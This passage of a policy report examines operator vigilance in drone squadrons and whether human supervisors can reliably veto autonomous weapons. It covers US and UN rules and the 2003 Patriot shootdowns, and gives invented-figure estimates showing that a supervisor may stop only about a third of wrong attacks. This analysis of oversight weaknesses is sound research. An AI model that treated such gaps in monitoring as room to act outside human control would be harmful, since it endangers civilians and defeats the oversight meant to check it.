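| Staff required | 2 people for 4 hours each | 2 people for 8 hours each |

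Advice on the length of a watch varies. Tvaryanas cites a recommendation to keep continuous vigilance tasks under four hours, which the first roster just fails to meet. He himself suggests changing operators after 6 to 10 hours, but bases this largely on studies of whole shifts. Fricke-Ernst, Kluge and Kötteritzsch (2011), in *Comparison of controller attention decrease during different break patterns in night shifts*, cite research in which safety risks began to rise in the second hour of work without a break, which favours hourly swaps.

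Which schedule is better can depend on how long operators perform poorly after a handover. Suppose an operator notices 85 percent of the people who appear during the first half hour of a watch and 75 percent after that, but only 60 percent in the first five minutes after a handover. If people are equally likely to appear at any time, the four-hour watches would catch 76.0 percent of them and the hourly swaps 78.2 percent. If the 60 percent rate lasted 15 minutes after each handover, the four-hour watches would do better, at 75.5 percent against 74.5.

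These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that an hour away always restores attention fully. The second break in the experiment by Ross and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. Still, the benefit of hourly swaps clearly depends on how quickly the incoming operator catches up. Watching alongside her colleague for ten minutes before each swap should help, but it would reduce the operators' combined rest by 70 minutes.

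Hourly swaps also take twice as many duty hours, which a squadron short of crews may not have. One relief operator covering short breaks at several stations would take fewer hours, but each break would need two handovers, one when the regular operator leaves and another when she returns.

### Can a squadron choose people who cope with boredom?

If some people can watch a quiet screen for hours without losing attention, choosing them as operators would avoid many of these handovers. The winner of Hart's experiment may be such a person, but nobody knows whether she would have won again on another day. The experiments with simulated drones give little guidance on how to find such people.

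Regular video gamers did worse than others at destroying targets in Hart's experiment, although action gamers tend to do better on laboratory attention tests. For the same utilization, the gamers' scores were 0.52 points worse on a two-point scale. According to Hart's equation, a gamer would have needed a utilization 5.7 percentage points higher to make up the difference. Gamers may find a slow mission especially dull. But Hart's sample of 30 people was too small, and the scores depended on too few targets, to justify rejecting gamers as operators.

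Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested nine students and found that boredom proneness, a person's general tendency to become bored, did not predict performance. But with nine people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed even a strong relationship. The results also cannot show how especially boredom-prone people would perform, because none of the students was especially prone to boredom.

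In a much larger sample of 131 students, Wohleber and colleagues found that temporary stress states predicted performance, while personality traits did not. A temporary state is of little use for hiring, because an applicant who feels engaged on the day of the test may feel different after six weeks of night shifts. It might be more useful for deciding who should take the first watch on a given night. However, if people report their state after the session, poor performance could have caused the stress.

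Lasting differences between people may still matter. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* cites evidence that motivation and a tendency to mind-wander help explain why some people's performance declines more than others'. But a selection test must measure each person reliably, and *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* notes that classic vigilance tasks are less reliable than fast tests because they produce few responses. Ranking Buser's airport screeners with even moderate reliability took about 100 artificial weapons per screener, while Hart's operators had only four targets.

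Even a good test might not improve performance much. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.3 with later detection rates, and the squadron accepts the higher-scoring half of applicants. Their average detection rate would be about 0.24 standard deviations above that of the whole group. If detection rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of 2.4 points. The squadron would have to reject half of its applicants to achieve this, which is a serious drawback when it is short of crews.

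There is very little evidence from serving crews on how to select operators. The boredom questionnaire that Thompson and colleagues gave Predator crews measured how they felt about their current job, not a lasting trait. Nearly all the pilots in that study found their work at least moderately boring, so the job is probably a bigger cause of boredom than their personalities. Tvaryanas cites research on Army crews showing that the pilots who land a drone by sight and the operators who fly it en route differ in several cognitive abilities. A single selection rule may therefore not suit every role.

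A squadron could test a selection rule by giving recruits a boredom questionnaire and an attention test, accepting them regardless of their scores, and recording how many artificial targets each one detected over the next year. It would then need to check whether any pattern held in a second group of recruits, because with enough questions about gaming, personality and habits, some answers would match the results by chance.

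Training might help more operators than selection. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, described by National Academies Press, people practised detection over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. Such training might work for a warning symbol that always looks the same, but it is less promising for watching a house, where anyone could come out, wearing anything.

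## Whether limits of attention undermine human supervision of autonomous weapons

A Reaper releases its weapons only on the crew's command, so no weapon fires when a sensor operator misses someone leaving a house. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can go ahead with a mistaken attack if its supervisor doesn't notice the mistake. Breaks, training and better alarms can improve the supervisor's chances of catching it, and governments have to decide whether those chances are good enough for the law to rely on.

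### Approval and veto

Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it finds and attacks targets by itself, comparing what its sensors detect with a target description that people gave it in advance. The person who activates it may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

Military writers distinguish two ways for a person to control attacks. A human in the loop must approve each attack before it happens. A human on the loop watches while the system attacks by itself, and can stop it. The operator may have the same display in both cases, but if she falls asleep, a weapon that needs her approval won't fire, while one that she can only veto will keep attacking.

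Supervisors have a veto because approving each shot takes time. A missile approaching a ship may arrive before anyone can study the radar track and authorize a shot, so a crew that had to approve every shot could be killed before it fired. Requiring approval also protects less than it seems to if the supervisor approves every shot, as busy people may do when automation rarely fails.

US planners expect to rely more on monitoring. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, covers targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

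### What the US directive requires

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area and the type of target before switching the weapon on, because the phrase does not require anyone to approve each attack.

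The directive classes human-on-the-loop weapons as "operator-supervised", and their operators must be able to step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Tests must show that an autonomous weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and that if it cannot, it stops or requests operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand the display and know how to switch functions on and off. Commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

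The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. It exempts some supervised weapons, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people. Supervision is therefore grounds for lighter review in the situations where the supervisor has the least time to act. The directive doesn't limit how long she may watch or how many weapons she may oversee, and it sets no minimum chance that she will stop a wrong attack.

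The requirements may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to them within 90 days and annual reviews after that. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week of the deadline, still treated the update as something the Pentagon had to complete. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 policy, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum.

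The update may have to settle what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This matters for supervision because a person who sees only the final recommendation has little chance of spotting a mistake made at an earlier step.

### What the UN talks have agreed

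The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take to ensure it.

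Several of those measures concern the supervisor's job. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. They should give operators training and understandable displays, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could follow the draft while using a weapon that nobody can stop, as long as the weapon eventually shuts itself down. The draft does not mention fatigue, the length of a watch or whether anyone is looking at the screen.

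The text changed before the group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the July version in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) because it kept detailed measures on human control. Austria later complained of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December draft therefore shows what the negotiators considered, but is only a rough guide to what they accepted. The group's chair told the same meeting that the adopted elements still require human judgment and control, and specify how people should exercise them.

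According to a United Nations transcript of the session before the adoption, the chair also explained that the elements define the weapons they cover by what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that can attack by itself would therefore seem to count as autonomous even while someone who can veto its attacks is watching. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a state could accept the elements without assigning anyone to watch the weapon continuously.

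The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the states gave the group two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding one immediately. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and decisions under the treaty require consensus. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifies what their supervisors must be able to do.

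### The chance of stopping a wrong attack

A supervisor can stop a wrong attack only if she is watching, notices that it is wrong, and acts before the weapon strikes. The chance that she succeeds is

P(stop) = P(watching) × P(noticing if watching) × P(acting in time if noticed)

Hart's volunteers faced the mission display, with or without doing something else, for 56 percent of their four hours. If a supervisor does the same, notices 80 percent of wrong attacks while watching and reacts in time to 70 percent of those, then

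0.56 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.31

The supervisor would stop about 31 percent of wrong attacks. The 80 and 70 percent figures are assumptions, and the 56 percent comes from volunteers who could use their phones. In the follow-up, nine students faced the display 88 percent of the time. Using that figure instead of 56 percent would raise the result to 49 percent.

The table shows how design choices could change each factor. Apart from the 0.56, all the figures are invented.

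| Design | Watching | Noticing | Acting in time | Wrong attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 31% |
| Alarm before each attack | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Display that shows the evidence for each target | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 37% |
| Longer countdown before firing | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 43% |
| All three, working very well | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 86% |
| More weapons for one supervisor | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 17% |

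The alarm helps less than its effect on watching suggests, because a supervisor called back to the screen has not followed what led to the attack. If the other two factors had stayed the same, the alarm would have raised the share of wrong attacks stopped to 53 percent. Three good measures together still let one wrong attack in seven go ahead. Each factor would have to reach about 97 percent to stop 90 percent of wrong attacks.

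Each probability in the formula already depends on the step before it, so the formula does not assume that the three factors are independent. It does need to use the operator's attention at the times when wrong attacks happen. If most of them happen at four in the morning, her average attention over the day may be much too high an estimate.

If the weapon needed the operator's approval to attack, instead of attacking unless she vetoed it, a wrong attack would go ahead only if she was watching and missed the mistake. With the starting values, 11 percent of wrong attacks would go ahead (0.56 × 0.2), compared with 69 percent under the veto. But justified attacks would also have to wait whenever she was looking away.

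A supervisor who vetoes whenever she is in doubt will also block more justified attacks. That may be acceptable for a drone hunting vehicles, but on a ship under missile attack, a mistaken veto could get the crew killed.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The best-known failures of supervised weapons involve the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects, and the system can leave the launch to the crew or fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot.

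The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the criteria for recognizing such missiles were very broad. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew also lacked communications equipment that could have given them a wider picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

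The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, conducted the official American review and published a summary in 2005. It found poor identification of friendly aircraft and too little information sharing between units. It also criticized the Patriot's operating procedure, which was largely automatic and taught crews to trust the software. This procedure could make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

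John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The general who asked for his help in 2004 suspected that crews lacked vigilance and trusted automation too much. He described the job as nearly a whole day of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley traced the problem to earlier decisions. Designers had automated the system without working out what that would demand of the crew. Tests had shown that it could misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fixed this adequately nor taught crews to expect it. Crews trained mostly through routine drills, which did not prepare them to judge when the computer was wrong.

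The evidence for misplaced trust and poor training is much stronger than the evidence for a vigilance decrement. The Tornado's attackers were watching and responded to the track. They failed to notice that the target was wrong, and had only a minute to find out. The general's description of the job makes it plausible that hours of quiet had dulled their attention, but neither official account shows that this happened that night.

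The Tornado is also a poor example of a failed veto. The crew launched the missile themselves, so requiring human approval for each attack would not have saved the aircraft. The Hornet case is closer to a failed veto. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the unit had to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If that account is right, constant attention to the screen would not have been enough, because the operators needed to understand what their own order would set off.

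### The case that the veto is nominal

In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has long campaigned for limits on autonomous weapons, ranks five kinds of control from most to least human involvement. In the first, a person deliberates about a target before starting an attack. In the second, software lists targets and a person chooses from them. In the third, software picks a target and a person must approve it. In the fourth, software picks the target and a person has limited time to veto the attack. In the fifth, no person is involved. Sharkey considers the limited veto unacceptable.

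His argument relies on the difference between fast, automatic judgments and slow, deliberate ones. Fast judgments tend to confirm what people already believe, suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence. A supervisor with only a few seconds to decide will probably make a fast judgment, starting from the computer's classification of the target as hostile. To veto the attack, she has to find a reason why the classification is wrong, and the most important clue might be something missing from the display, such as a weapon.

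A weak veto can also make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. After a mistaken attack, a commander could blame the supervisor, who could truthfully reply that she had six seconds and no way to check.

This argument is persuasive for short countdowns but weaker for quiet watches, because researchers do not seem to have published any experiment that measures how often people veto a wrong attack after uneventful hours. Sharkey relies on general psychology, and the closest experiments have mixed results. Tired students in Berlin checked a computer's diagnosis more carefully than rested ones did, and the students in the long tank task agreed with their aid less often over time. Neither group had to stop a weapon that was already acting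 on its own.

### The case that design can make it real

Defenders of the veto can accept most of this but reply that Sharkey describes a badly designed job. The weapon could sound an alarm before each attack, show why it chose the target and leave enough time for a decision. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, counts users' understanding of a system as a key part of meaningful control. Hawley's analysis supports this, since a crew that had practised with false missiles might have doubted the one on the screen.

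The main difficulty with a veto is that the operator may not have time to use it. The idle drone operator in the hypothetical example needed 64 seconds to act even with an alarm, slightly longer than the Patriot crew had for the whole decision. Designers can lengthen the countdown when the target is a parked truck, but then there would usually be time to require approval instead, which is safer because the weapon does not fire if nobody answers. The military therefore has the clearest use for a veto when time is short, but that is also when the operator is least likely to act in time.

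A veto would not keep a drone under supervision when it loses contact with its base, though a designer might still want one because the drone could not ask for approval. Nobody could send the veto until the link returned, so the drone would have to hold its fire until then or attack without supervision.

Armed forces could at least measure whether a particular veto works. They could insert simulated wrong attacks into ordinary shifts, as airports do with artificial weapons in X-ray images, and count how many the supervisors stop. If supervisors stopped 59 out of 59, the force could be 95 percent confident they stop more than 95 percent of attacks of that kind. At one test per shift, this would take 59 shifts. The simulated mistakes would also have to resemble real ones. Both the directive and the December draft call for realistic testing, but neither sets a pass mark for the supervisor.

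### The case for judgment before activation

Another approach uses limits set before the mission, rather than monitoring during it, as the main safeguard. People decide in advance what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. They can do this when rested, with a lawyer and intelligence staff in the room, so vigilance hardly matters. Turkey's reading of the UN text and the American phrase about appropriate human judgment are both compatible with this approach. Russia told the September meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its form.

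Limiting the number of attacks a weapon can make can prevent as much harm as a much better supervisor. Suppose a weapon would make 100 attacks, 5 of them wrong. A supervisor who stops 31 percent of the wrong attacks would let 3.4 through on average, while one who stops 86 percent would let 0.7 through. With a limit of 20 attacks, the poor supervisor would also let only 0.7 through, because only one of the 20 would be wrong on average. But the weapon would also make 76 fewer justified attacks, which a commander might not accept.

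Conditions can change after an attack is planned. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. To reduce this danger, it wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

Time limits reduce the same danger. If civilians have a 2 percent chance of entering an area in any given hour, the chance that some will have entered is 2 percent after one hour but about 22 percent after twelve. The planners' judgment is therefore less likely to be out of date if the weapon shuts down after an hour. If it loiters all day, somebody has to keep watching for changes, which is the long monitoring task that planning was supposed to replace.

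### Human control without automation also fails

People make terrible targeting mistakes without autonomous weapons. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, begins with his Ranger platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. The error in the title is a human one, although he presents the essay as a case for human judgment. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members who were alert, under great stress and in the loop reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system correctly recorded that it was climbing.

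These cases show that a weak veto should be compared with people who make mistakes, not with a perfect human, though they do not show that automation would have done better. If a weapon chose wrongly in 2 percent of its attacks and a supervisor stopped 31 percent of those, 1.4 percent of the intended attacks would still go wrong, which would be better than people who chose wrongly 5 percent of the time. If the weapon's error rate were 10 percent, 6.9 percent would go wrong, and the people would make fewer errors. The veto's weakness therefore matters most when the weapon is unreliable or its reliability is unknown.

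Russia argues that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm in war. Evidence to test that claim is hard to obtain because, as Anews notes, public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. A low average error rate could also be misleading, because copies of the same software may all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar situation, while a human crew's mistake is more likely to be limited to that crew.

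### The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban can use the missing experiments to argue that if a weapon is acceptable only because a supervisor can stop it, those who want to use it should have to show that the supervisor can. Until they do, states should treat it like a weapon with no supervisor. This argument does not require proof that supervisors would always fail to stop the weapon, and the rule would prevent armed forces from meeting a legal requirement by putting a tired person in front of a screen.

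Most proposals in the UN talks use a broader test. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, one delegation at a January 2026 consultation also wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow meaningful human control. Whether such a ban would cover a weapon whose attacks a person can veto depends on what "meaningful" requires. A veto that stops 31 percent of wrong attacks would be hard to call meaningful if it were the only safeguard, but states have not agreed on any figure.

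The strongest objection to banning every weapon that relies on a human veto is that the ban would include systems that protect ships and cities from missiles arriving too fast for individual approval. Removing these systems could lead to more deaths than their mistakes cause. An exception for missile defence would meet this objection, but the Patriot deaths show that the exempted systems would still need better identification of friendly aircraft, and their operators better training.

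The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people avoids some of the uncertainty about attention. The ICRC argues that such weapons would pose a serious risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A supervisor would have to recognize a surrender on a video feed, perhaps after hours without incident, and stop the attack within seconds. This task combines the hardest parts of monitoring, and nobody has shown that people can do it reliably. The rule would still allow missile defences because they target objects that are military by nature. But friendly fighter aircraft are also military by nature, so the rule would not have protected the crews of the Tornado and the Hornet.
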